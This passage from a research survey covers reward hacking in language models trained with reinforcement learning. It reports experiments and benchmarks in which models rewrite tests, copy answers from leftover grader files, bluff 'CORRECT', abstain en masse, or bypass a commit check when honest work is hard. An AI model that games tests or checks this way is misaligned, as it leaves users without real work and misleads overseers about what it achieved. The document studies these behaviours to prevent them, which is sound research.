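Exploitation did not take off, even though the models probably had much to gain from it. In a later version of the collection, an unmodified Qwen3-8B solved 15.3 percent of the problems and exploited 0.9 percent, even with a prompt that asked it to hack. Such a prompt may well lower the honest rate, but most of the reward was clearly still available. Low honest success therefore does not seem to be enough to make exploitation take off.

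EleutherAI suspected that the model family was responsible. It fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested the models on 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35 percent of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25 percent of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5 percent. The families do differ, but Qwen3-4B learned the run_tests() exploit in every hard-set run, so the family can't be the whole explanation.

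The number of problems each exploit works on seems at least as important. The run_tests() exploit works on all 992 problems in its set. In EleutherAI's later description of its collection, each faulty grader is vulnerable to only one kind of exploit, so with 750 problems and 26 kinds, each kind would work on about 29 problems. If a policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 rollouts and makes 16 attempts per problem, it gets about 16 rewarded exploits in one pass over 992 problems, but only about one every two passes over 29 problems. Learning one kind of exploit may also do little to help the policy learn another.

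*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested how an exploit's difficulty affects whether a model learns it by hiding the answers to math problems in the prompt and making some of the hints harder to use. It reports that a Qwen model learned to copy a plain answer within a few training steps, but took longer when it had to work the answer out from an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3. The model eventually earned nearly full reward in every version. The harder hints delayed the exploit without preventing it, although a delay can look like prevention if the run ends too early.

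A follow-up from August 2026 supports the point about how widely exploits work. According to the model card *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, EleutherAI trained a Qwen3-8B model on documents about its graders' weaknesses, which raised the exploit rate from 0.9 to 2.1 percent. Most of the model's exploits were of three kinds. Reinforcement learning led to near-total exploitation within tens of steps on training sets where many problems were open to those three, but not on sets with few such problems. The model was the same, so the difference came from the share of problems where a familiar exploit worked. Training on the documents had also cut the honest success rate to 7.9 percent, which may have made it easier for exploitation to take over.

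### Do more capable models exploit more?

Older work found that stronger models hacked more, whereas they should hack less if models hack because they can't do the task. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game, using nine flawed rewards. They varied the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, the flawed reward led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly at a certain model size.

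In one traffic simulation, the intended goal was short commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to let cars merge smoothly onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop the merging cars altogether. Traffic on the highway then moved faster, but the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

Like larger networks, more training and finer control could lower true reward, but the effect wasn't universal. In the Atari game, one reward function rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points, which was the true goal.

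Unlike a language model that fails every test, even a weak traffic controller earned a fair amount of reward. Stopping the merging cars earned more, but only larger networks found this exploit. On pass-or-fail tasks, greater capability can also help a model find honest solutions, which leaves it less to gain from an exploit. Whether a stronger model hacks more depends on whether its ability to find exploits grows faster than its ability to solve tasks honestly.

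Later studies of language models give no clear answer:

- Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen coding models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the grader and how to satisfy it, which could make exploits easier to find.
- Khalifa and colleagues found that some models learned to hack during training and others did not. When tested on other tasks, the models hacked less often on LeetCode than on an easier programming benchmark, perhaps because hard problems also made the hacks harder to carry out.
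- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen model on medical questions, with a weak judge as the grader. By the verdict of three stronger judges, the larger models gave better answers. Yet the share of newly earned credit that the stronger judges rejected grew at a similar rate in all three.
- Prime Intellect repeated its keyword experiment with a model of 3 billion parameters, which took 66 steps to start hacking instead of 64. The company reads this as slower hacking in the larger model, but a gap of two steps is too small to support that.

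These studies gave every model the same tasks. A larger model can solve those tasks honestly more easily, which should reduce hacking. In practice, teams can keep honest success low by giving stronger models harder tasks. The stronger model would then have as much to gain from an exploit as the weaker one, and a better chance of finding it.

Comparing published hacking rates across models won't settle the question, because the models differ in training, prompts and tasks as well as size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this point and cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the grader in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of the same size with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent.

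## Experiments in which growing skill competes with bluffing

An exploit that earns more reward than honest work early in a run may earn less than honest work later, because training also makes honest work succeed more often. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this possibility in experiments where a model chooses between a claim that always earns a fixed reward and an honest attempt that can earn more but sometimes fails. They varied the rewards and recorded which behavior remained at the end of training.

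### When a bluff pays more than an attempt

In the coding version, the model reads a specification and a short Python function and decides whether the function is correct. For example, one function should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression, *a* + (*n* − 1)*d*, but the faulty version uses *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. The model can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. The grader accepts *a* = 1, *d* = 2, *n* = 5 because the correct answer is 9 and the faulty function returns 7.

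The model can also answer CORRECT. Tests can't confirm that answer, because a program that passes them all may still fail on an untested input. A grader that relies on tests therefore rewards CORRECT on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov recreated that situation by rewarding CORRECT without running any tests. Calling a buggy program correct, which they term a *bluff*, is then an exploit that always earns reward.

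Let *b* be the reward for CORRECT and *r* the reward for BUGGY with a counterexample that works. Let *p* be the probability that the counterexample works when the model tries one. A failed counterexample earns nothing, so an attempt earns *pr* on average. Now take a group of *n* rollouts on one buggy program, of which *k* bluff and *n* − *k* attempt a counterexample. The group's expected average reward is (*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*)/*n*. Subtracting it from what each kind of rollout earns gives the expected advantages:

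bluff: ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)(*b* − *pr*)

attempt: (*k*/*n*)(*pr* − *b*)

The number of bluffs changes the size of these advantages but not their signs. In any group that contains both kinds of rollout, the update favors the bluff on average if *b* is larger than *pr*, and the attempt if *pr* is larger. The simple prediction is that honest verdicts survive when *pr*/*b* > 1. One of the coding models, with 3 billion parameters, started at *p* = 0.735, so with *b* set to 0.3, the reward for a working counterexample would have to exceed about 0.41 to meet this condition.

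This comparison uses expected reward per attempt, one of the three meanings of "cheapest path." If *r* is 1.25 times *b*, a policy whose counterexamples work 90 percent of the time has a ratio of 1.13, and a policy whose counterexamples work 60 percent of the time has a ratio of 0.75. Under the same grader, then, honest verdicts earn more on average for the stronger policy, while bluffing earns more for the weaker one. Pan and colleagues saw the reverse in some of their simulations.

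Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven setups: four with a logic task, two with coding models, and one with school math problems where the sure option was "I don't know." They measured honesty as the share of buggy programs, or their equivalents, for which the model's most likely answer was the honest verdict. A run *survives* if honesty is at least 60 percent at its last test and *collapses* if it is at most 20 percent. No run with a starting ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs with a starting ratio below 1 survived, which the simple comparison doesn't predict.

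### The pull from programs that really are correct

The comparison covers only buggy programs, but half of the training programs are correct, and training reinforces the verdict CORRECT on those. The same parameters produce the verdict on every program, so this also makes the model more likely to output CORRECT for buggy ones.

Bottman and Oblomkov call the size of this pull κ. They derive that an update makes the model more honest on buggy programs when *pr*/*b* > 1 + κ, where *p* now gives more weight to programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull is strong when many correct programs still get mixed verdicts and when an update on one kind of program strongly changes the verdict on the other. It fades as the model comes to answer CORRECT consistently on correct programs, because a group with identical verdicts no longer pushes the model toward either verdict. The derivation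 assumes small steps and replaces the interactions between individual programs with averages.

κ therefore affects the start of a run more than its end. For both coding models, 1 + κ was about 2.1 before reinforcement learning. At a ratio of 1.25, the 3-billion-parameter coder initially called 66 percent of buggy programs buggy. This share fell to 26 percent after 10 steps and to zero after 30, stayed near zero until step 60, and then climbed to 39 percent by step 100, when the run ended. A team that stopped at step 60 would have concluded that these payoffs teach bluffing.

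Training the same model on buggy programs alone removes the incentive to answer CORRECT. In the only such run, the model called 92 percent of buggy programs buggy after 10 steps, with no early drop. But because nothing reinforced CORRECT, by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

### How practice reversed a losing payoff

Most of the evidence comes from the logic task. Each problem lists some facts, some if-then rules and a goal, and the model decides whether the goal follows. If it does, the model can give a proof. If it doesn't, the model can list every statement that does follow, and a program can check that the list is complete and omits the goal. The grader gave a reward of 1 for a valid proof, 0.6 for an unproved claim that the goal follows, and *r* for a valid list. Bluffing in this task means claiming that a goal follows when it doesn't.

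On problems with proofs two levels deep, the starting model wrote a valid list in 77 percent of its attempts. With *r* at 0.737, the average reward was 0.57 for an attempt and 0.60 for a bluff, a ratio of 0.95, so the rewards favored bluffing at first. But the checker rewarded only valid lists, so training also made the model's lists more reliable. By step 160, 86 to 87 percent of attempts on new problems were valid, which raised the average reward for an attempt to about 0.64 and the ratio to 1.06 or 1.07.

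Honesty fell in the meantime, since bluffs paid more during the early steps and the pull from derivable goals helped them too. Bottman and Oblomkov ran this setup four times with the problems in different orders, and each run came back:

| Run at a starting ratio of 0.95 | Lowest honesty at any test | Honesty at step 160 | Honesty at step 160 with random pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 85% | 0% |
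| 2 | 6% | 68% | 1% |
| 3 | 48% | 78% | 0% |
| 4 | 39% | 83% | 0% |

The last column is from a control experiment with a random reward. The final values come from curves that were still fluctuating widely. The fourth run rose to 72 percent by step 80, fell to 42 percent by step 140, and reached 83 percent at step 160.

The reward curve would have shown little of this, because bluffing and honesty earn nearly the same reward on problems whose goal doesn't follow. On those problems, a policy that always bluffs earns 0.60, and one that always attempts a list and succeeds 87 percent of the time earns 0.64.

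### A lottery with the same average pay

Something other than growing skill could have caused these recoveries. For example, the pull from derivable goals also fades during training. To separate the two causes, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. An honest verdict now earned *r* with 77 percent probability, whether or not the list was valid.

At the start, the lottery matches the checker in average reward, the reward for bluffing, and the influence of derivable goals. But the lottery rewards a valid list no more than an invalid one, so training doesn't reinforce better lists, and the ratio stays at 0.95 throughout. If the checked runs recover and the lottery runs don't, it is probably because only the checker rewards better lists.

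All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed. Including other ratios and a harder version of the task, there were nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, and the lottery run collapsed in every pair. Of the nine checked runs, five survived, two ended in between and two collapsed. If the two rewards were equally good at keeping runs honest, chance would produce a difference in survival this large about 1.5 percent of the time. Two lottery runs above the threshold ended 87 and 100 percent honest, so random rewards don't cause bluffing by themselves. The share of valid lists stayed near 77 percent in those two runs, while it rose to 86 or 87 percent in the matching checked runs.

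The model in a checked run could also raise its success rate by attempting only the easier problems. To test for this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the trained model's attempts with the starting model's success on the same problems. Late in the runs at 0.95, the share of valid attempts was 12 percentage points higher for the trained model than for the starting model. About 11 of those points came from writing better lists and about 1 from choosing easier problems.

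The lottery is an imperfect control because it also removes the differences between problems. With the checker, attempts on an easy problem succeed more often than average, so some groups favor honesty from the first step even when the overall ratio is 0.95. Under the lottery, attempts have the same poor chance of reward on every problem. That difference may have kept attempts common for longer in the checked runs, but choosing easier problems had only a tiny effect, which suggests that the difference wasn't the main cause. All five surviving runs also began from the same model, so the comparison is weaker evidence about other models than nine pairs might suggest.

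A linear classifier fitted to the model's activations before reinforcement learning could still separate the two kinds of problem when applied unchanged to ten collapsed models. In each model, it scored a random problem whose goal follows higher than a random problem whose goal doesn't in 92 to 99 percent of comparisons. A model that gives few honest verdicts at the end of a run may therefore still be able to recognize the cases that call for them.

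### How narrow the winning band is

Learning overcame the payoff only when the starting ratio was just below 1. On the two-level problems, every run checked at a starting ratio of 0.80 collapsed, one of two survived at 0.93, and all four survived at 0.95.

Arithmetic explains part of this. At a ratio of 0.80, the model would need to produce valid lists in 97 percent of its attempts before they earned as much reward as bluffs, and training raised it only to about 87 percent. If the method can't do better than that, attempts can't overtake bluffs in any run with a starting ratio below about 0.89, however long the model keeps making them. Just above 0.89, the model could eventually become good enough, but it may stop making attempts before then, which would leave training with none to improve.

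Bottman and Oblomkov also simulated the competition between skill and bluffing, using constants fitted only to runs outside the disputed range. In the simulation, the outcome was uncertain between roughly 0.92 and 0.95. At 0.93, a checked run had a 15 to 59 percent chance of surviving, depending on how they modeled the optimizer. The two real runs at 0.93 looked alike in honesty and in the validity of their attempts through step 30. The one that later survived then fell faster at first, so early measurements would not have identified it.

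The simulation's hardest test used problems with proofs three levels deep. The starting model wrote valid lists in 66 percent of its attempts, and the ratio was 0.92. Before the runs finished, the researchers recorded a prediction that each of three checked runs had a 4 to 13 percent chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. No checked run survived within 160 steps, and every lottery run ended at 0.2 percent or less.

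The three checked runs ended at 20, 36 and 47 percent honest, and all three had become more honest over the last 20 steps. At the end, 76 to 78 percent of their attempts on new problems were valid, above the 72 percent needed for attempts to earn as much reward as bluffs. More training might have brought some of the runs above 60 percent honest, but the researchers did not test this.

Suppose the same band held for another task where attempts must succeed 80 percent of the time to match the exploit. A policy that starts at 76 percent would probably improve in time, but one that starts at 70 percent would probably end up bluffing. Learning can close a small skill gap, but the gap at most capability-limited plateaus is much larger.

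### Raising skill first, then cutting the payoff

A skilled policy can stay honest under rewards that would have made it bluff early in training. This suggests training in two stages. The trainer first gives large rewards for checked honest answers, so that *p* rises, and later lowers *r* relative to *b*. This change is safe if *pr*/*b* exceeds 1 at the new rewards, with *p* measured on the trained model.

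Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on the two-level problems by training for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0. The success rate rose from 77 to about 87 percent. They then cut the payoffs to the level that had given the starting model a ratio of 0.95. The trained model's ratio at those payoffs was 1.06, and honesty stayed between 89 and 99 percent for another 100 steps. Bluffs reappeared, reaching about 8 percent of rollouts on problems whose goal doesn't follow, but fell below 2 percent by the end.

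On the three-level problems, the first stage rewarded only valid proofs and valid lists, and the success rate rose from 66 to 77 percent over 200 steps. The researchers then switched to payoffs at which the ratio was 0.92 for the starting model and 1.07 for the trained model. Three runs from this one trained model never fell below 67 percent honest and ended at 78 to 82 percent, while the runs that used these payoffs from the start ended at 20 to 47 percent.

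However, the two-stage runs had more training in total (360 steps against 160 on the three-level problems). Since the single-stage runs were still improving when they ended, some of the difference may come from the extra steps. The two-level result also comes from a single run.

In another run, the first stage used the lottery instead of the checker. The model stayed honest during that stage, but its success rate didn't rise. After the cut, its ratio was 0.93, and honesty fell to 29 percent before recovering to 83 percent. Using the checker during the generous stage therefore seems to prevent the drop in honesty. However, a model that enters the second stage slightly below the threshold may still recover.

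### Paying too much for "buggy"

If the reward for answering BUGGY is too high, the model starts to report bugs in correct programs, because updates on buggy programs also affect its verdict on correct ones. The simple comparison leaves out this effect, so a larger *r* always favors honesty and there is no reason to lower the reward for it. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that the false reports would begin at a ratio of about 2.2 in their two coding models, then trained each model once at 2 and once at 3. The test set had equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so the last column is the average of the two before it.

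| Model and ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Coder, ratio 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| Coder, ratio 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, before training | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ratio 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ratio 3 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At a ratio of 3, both models caught far more bugs, but neither model's verdicts were better overall than before training, and the coder's were worse. A team that measured only the share of bugs caught would have preferred the higher payoff.

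Training models to repair programs can have a similar side effect. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports the share of correct programs that models leave unchanged when asked to debug them. In a model with 4 billion parameters, GRPO with a reward only for passing unit tests lowered this share from 30.6 to 19.3 percent. The drop was smaller in larger models, at about 6 percentage points with 9 billion parameters and 4 with 27 billion.

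In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered a different version of the payoff problem when they trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge competition programs. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model could do well by rejecting nearly everything without running any code, because 85 percent of the training programs were faulty. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to less than one. Training reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56 and 58 percent.

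Deng and colleagues then gave a reward of only 0.05 for a correct rejection by itself and added 0.75 for an input that broke the program. Small rewards for the steps in between brought the total for a full, verified rejection to 1.00. After training with this reward, the model broke 62.7 percent of the faulty test programs, up from 40.6 percent, and its average verdict accuracy on a mixed set of faulty and correct programs rose from 71.4 to 87.4 percent. This is encouraging evidence from a much larger model than those of Bottman and Oblomkov, although Deng and colleagues did not measure *p* or test where the threshold lay.

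### The same contest with a safe fallback

The sure option can be one that developers want the model to use occasionally, such as saying "I don't know." The arithmetic is the same, but a model that collapses to this option gives up on tasks it could do.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small network to navigate mazes. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, reaching an easy-to-reach safe square earned a smaller reward *c*, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned nothing. With a standard method and *c* at 0.1, the policy stopped using the safe square. At 0.2 it kept some ability to reach the goal but soon plateaued, and at 0.3 and above it always went to the safe square. The researchers observed that useful learning was possible when *c* was below the policy's success rate. This is the condition *pr*/*b* > 1 again, with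 *r* = 1 and *b* = *c*.

Arora and colleagues attribute the collapse to vanishing updates, which occur as the policy becomes nearly certain to choose the safe option. In a math experiment with *c* at 0.4, standard training drove a 1.7-billion-parameter model to abstain on every training problem. They then trained on a weighted sum of the log probability of success and the log probability of avoiding an error, which keeps the updates from vanishing. The model trained this way solved 21 percent of the problems and abstained on 58 percent.

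The second model also earns more under the original reward, averaging 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.44, while a model that always abstains earns 0.40. Standard training therefore got stuck below a level that the same model could reach, a policy-relative plateau caused by the sure option.

In *Abstention as an Action* (2026), Che, Yuan and colleagues analyze a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model drifts toward abstaining on every question if answering them all would lose reward on average. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't stop the drift, because its effect weakens along with the reward signal as answers become rare. Average reward rises from a negative value toward zero and levels off, which looks like successful training even though the model is answering fewer questions.

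Such a retreat can be temporary. For *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with the same kind of reward. With λ at 10, the model's answer was "I don't know" on 97 percent of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10 percent by step 300. With λ at 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary rise in abstention as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the model's skill may have improved until answering earned more reward than abstaining, as in their logic runs. A lottery control could distinguish the two explanations, but they did not run one for abstention.

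Their own math experiment is at least consistent with the second explanation. The starting model was right on 70 percent of the problems it answered. At one penalty, answering earned more reward on average than abstaining only if accuracy was above 75 percent. The model passed that threshold within 40 training steps and still answered 94 percent of new problems at the end. At a harsher penalty, the threshold was 90 percent, and the model's accuracy reached at most 80 percent. It then abstained on at least 99 percent of new problems, including every one that it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

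### From a guaranteed bluff to exploits that a policy must find

The experiments of Bottman and Oblomkov used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and runs of 30 to 200 steps. Each coding run used a single random seed, as did most of the runs that mark the edges of the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov also deliberately set the reward for bluffing above zero. When the logic checker rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the models stayed 90 to 99.5 percent honest.

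They also left out a common step, dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. They calculated that this step would lower the threshold on the two-level problems from a ratio of 1 to about 0.77, the point where *r* equals *b*. The division turns even a slightly higher reward into a large push, in this case toward honesty. They did not test this prediction by training with the division.

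Che and colleagues find that the division can also remove the effect of a penalty's size. When only one rollout in a group of 16 answers and the rest abstain, its advantage after division is 3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the size of λ. With λ at 4.5, the rewards favor answering only above an 82 percent chance of being right, but training in this situation favors answering above 50 percent. A threshold that a developer calculates from the rewards alone can therefore be wrong for the training method in use.

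The bluff is unusually easy because it takes one familiar word and never fails. The model also sometimes produces it before training, so it doesn't have to search for an exploit. Most exploits first have to appear in a rollout, which gives honest skill more time to grow. But an exploit can also improve with practice. In Wu and Tang's test-rewriting runs, the exploit's success rate rose until it overtook that of honest solving in all five random seeds for both models.

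A larger difference is that a pass-or-fail grader usually gives an exploit the same reward as a correct solution. If the exploit always works, *r* equals *b* and the ratio is *p*, which can't exceed 1. Learning then shrinks the exploit's lead on a problem but can't reverse it. Honest work can earn more on average only if the grader rewards it more or the exploit sometimes fails.

When the exploit sometimes fails, the ratio becomes the honest success rate divided by the exploit's acceptance rate. For the single-brace exploit in the math experiments of Lyu and colleagues, this ratio was about 0.26 on the hard problems and 1.21 on the easy ones, which is consistent with the finding that exploits did not take hold on the easy set.

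## Tests of finished models on harder and impossible tasks

Researchers can test how a finished model behaves when it is unlikely to succeed honestly. These tests measure the behavior it learned in training, not what further training would reinforce. The model isn't updated during a test, so exploiting the grader, trying again or giving up doesn't make the same choice more likely next time. A model that cheats in 2 percent of test runs might cheat constantly after more training, or stop altogether, depending on what else earns reward.

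### Harder games with the same exploits

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models three puzzle games and access to a simulated file system. In Wordle, the player guesses a secret five-letter word. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles into order. Each game had two planted exploits: a hidden file with the solution, and a bug in the source code, which the model could read. The Wordle program, for instance, padded guesses that were too short with letters from the secret word.

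The researchers set five levels of difficulty for each game. They cut the number of Wordle guesses from six to two, raised the number of disks from three to seven, and shuffled the tiles with 5 to 50 moves. Each model played each game ten times at each level, for 750 games in all. For most combinations of model and game, the exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty. With only ten games per setting, a single game shifts the rate by 10 percentage points, so the upward trend shared by most combinations is better evidence than the curve for any one of them.

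The Tower of Hanoi shows that an exploit can save much more work on a harder task. Moving *n* disks legally takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The planted bug lets the player put larger disks on smaller ones, which cuts the minimum to 2*n* − 1. This saves two moves with three disks (5 instead of 7) and 114 moves with seven disks (13 instead of 127).

However, a longer game also gives a model more chances to make an illegal move by mistake, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model may trigger a bug by accident. Wordle's harder levels allow fewer guesses, so they avoid the problem of longer games. In one two-guess game, a model read the source code, noted that the padding was a "cheat mechanism", then found the answer file and submitted the word.

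The standard prompt didn't forbid opening other files, so some models may have treated it as allowed. When the prompt explicitly prohibited hacks, all five models hacked less often, but the rates did not fall to zero.

### Impossible versions of coding tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found the opposite relationship with difficulty. The researchers changed the tests in two coding benchmarks so that no correct program could pass. One version altered the expected result of a single test, and the other added a test that required a different result for the same input. The prompt told models not to edit the tests and to stop if the tests were flawed, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

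ImpossibleBench includes both versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems that OpenAI later audited, and of 103 contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench. When one test's expected result was altered, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems.

On average, models cheated more often on the SWE-bench tasks when the original task was easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that cheating on a complex task also takes more work, because an agent may have to understand a large codebase before it can find a shortcut.

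The way they count cheating may contribute too. A model that edits the tests can skip the real task, but one that adds a special case for the altered test must still pass all the others to be counted, which usually means solving the rest of the task. Suppose a model adds a special case in 60 percent of attempts at any difficulty, and can do the remaining work on 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones. Its measured cheating rate would be 54 percent on easy tasks and 30 percent on hard ones, even though it adds special cases equally often on both.

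The range of difficulty was also narrow. According to the research group Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39 percent of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52 percent. They estimated that only three tasks would take more than four hours.

The two findings can both be right because the researchers varied different things. Roth and colleagues made honest play harder and left the exploits unchanged. Honest work can't pass an impossible task, so making the original task harder can't lower the chance of honest success, but it can make cheating harder.

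### Hacks on easier and harder benchmarks

Khalifa and colleagues give a similar explanation for their models' lower hacking rates on LeetCode, where hacks are harder to carry out. They tested three models trained on Countdown-Code, with up to three visible tests per problem. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, 17 to 41 percent were hacks on HumanEval, which has fairly simple functions, compared with 10 to 14 percent on LeetCode.

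The drop is more striking because it is in hacks as a share of all passes. Honest passes should be rarer on hard problems, which would raise that share if hacking stayed equally easy. Suppose 100 attempts on the easier benchmark give 60 honest passes and 40 hacks. If honest passes halve to 30 on the harder benchmark, hacks have to fall to about 5 to make up 14 percent of passes.

The explanation fits some hacks better than others. One model's function returned 1 for every input, which worked because both visible tests expected 1. This would fail on a harder problem with more varied answers. But another model compared the input with the visible examples and returned the listed answers. That takes no more skill on LeetCode, so difficulty is probably not the whole reason.

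Two transcripts from Countdown-Code show hacking after an honest attempt failed. The task was to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. A 3-billion-parameter model tried only addition and subtraction, reached 175, and changed the target to 175. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped looking for an expression and rewrote the test to accept anything. The solution 83 − 96/6 − 10 would have earned the reward honestly, but the exploits were easier for the models to find. That solution needs division, which the small model in the earlier Countdown project also failed to combine with other steps.

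The training curves of these models give less clear evidence about cause. In two models, hacking began at about the time true reward leveled off, and in two others, true reward fell as hacking began. As in the run by Beigi and colleagues, the plateau could have caused the hacking or been an early effect of it.

### The difficulty of honest work relative to the exploit

These results suggest that exploit rates depend on how hard honest work is compared with the exploit. Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of the exploit by hiding the Wordle answer at six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among many others, with the key in a separate folder. In 30 games per model at each level, exploit rates fell as the file became harder to reach.

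Two of the models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, exploited in every game when the prompt told them where the file was, and never at any other level. At the second level, they only had to list the contents of the folder they were already in, so lack of skill can't explain the drop; they apparently didn't look for the file.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made honest work harder in a more realistic setting. Thirteen models processed data, searched logs, sped up programs and rebuilt damaged datasets. In one task, agents had to extract matching records from a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly took about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 used two by finding a leftover grader file and copying the answers from it.

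The hard versions of the tasks had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, while the exploits were meant to stay the same. The median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23, and exploit rates rose in all 13 models. Thaman concludes that models use exploits when honest solutions become complex enough relative to the shortcuts.

Longer runs could produce much of the same increase, because each extra tool call is another opportunity to exploit. The last column below shows the expected exploitation rate when a run grows from 12 calls to 23, assuming the model has a fixed chance of exploiting at each call.

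| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks | Predicted from longer runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

For the models that exploited often, the increase is about what longer runs would produce, so there is no sign that they became more likely to exploit at any given step. Exploit rates rose by more than predicted for the models that rarely exploited, as the relative-difficulty account would suggest, but Thaman notes that individual increases from near zero are not statistically significant.

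The small rates also call for caution because they don't fit the number of steps scored. Each model faced at most 60 separately scored steps in each family of tasks, so a single exploit would give a rate of at least about 1.7 percent. The reported rates for DeepSeek-V3 in the four families are between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, so they can't be simple shares of those steps.

Thaman also made exploiting harder by removing leftover files, protecting the grader and checking intermediate steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. If models had exploited mainly because they couldn't do the tasks, success should have fallen further. Either most of the models could have finished honestly, even though exploiting was easier, or their exploits had failed the hidden checks anyway.

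### Giving up instead of cheating

A harder task doesn't always lead to more cheating, because a model can also quit. *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with an agent that had to install an automatic check on a Python package and then commit (save) a change. The check blocks every commit while the code contains type errors, and the package already had some. The agent could fix them, bypass or disable the check, or quit.

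The experiment ran Qwen3-Coder-30B 100 times at each of three error counts. A few runs ended with neither a commit nor a decision to quit.

| Errors in the package | Honest commits | Workaround commits | Quit without committing | Quit without any repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 58 | 1 |
| 51 | 0 | 33 | 64 | 50 |
| 258 | 0 | 22 | 76 | 71 |

Bypassing the check took the same small effort each time, while the honest work grew almost 26-fold. The rate of cheating did not detectably rise, although relative difficulty alone would predict much more of it. With this many runs, the experiment could detect only a change of about 19 percentage points or more, so the rate may still have risen modestly. The model clearly gave up sooner, as the median length of runs that ended in quitting fell from 56 steps with 10 errors to 17 steps with 258 errors.

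Changing the prompt could reverse much of this. With 258 errors, one run in 100 began a real repair when the prompt promised all-or-nothing grading, compared with 41 when it promised partial credit. There were 12 workaround commits in each condition. Zhong and colleagues instead let models flag a task for human help and stop. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent.

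When tested, a model can quit instead of cheating, but in training quitting would usually earn no reward. Suppose a grader rewarded every commit that went through. With 10 errors, 15 of the 40 rewarded runs would be honest. With 258 errors, all 22 rewarded runs would be workarounds, so every positive update would favor cheating. Training would push the model toward cheating much more strongly with 258 errors, even though it cheats about equally often in both conditions. Prime Intellect's keyword experiment fits this pattern, since the exploit spread fastest when the model earned almost no reward from the visible task.

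### Pressure without added difficulty

Repeated failure may also change how a model behaves, whatever the difficulty of the task. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested this by applying theories of human crime to AI agents. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as recognizing a palindrome, and gave each five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. They told the agents in the prompt that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed.

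Five models attempted every task under three conditions: no pressure, a message about repeated failure and criticism, or a threat of shutdown. In half of the 600 runs, the prompt also said that a human would review all file changes. The two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent.

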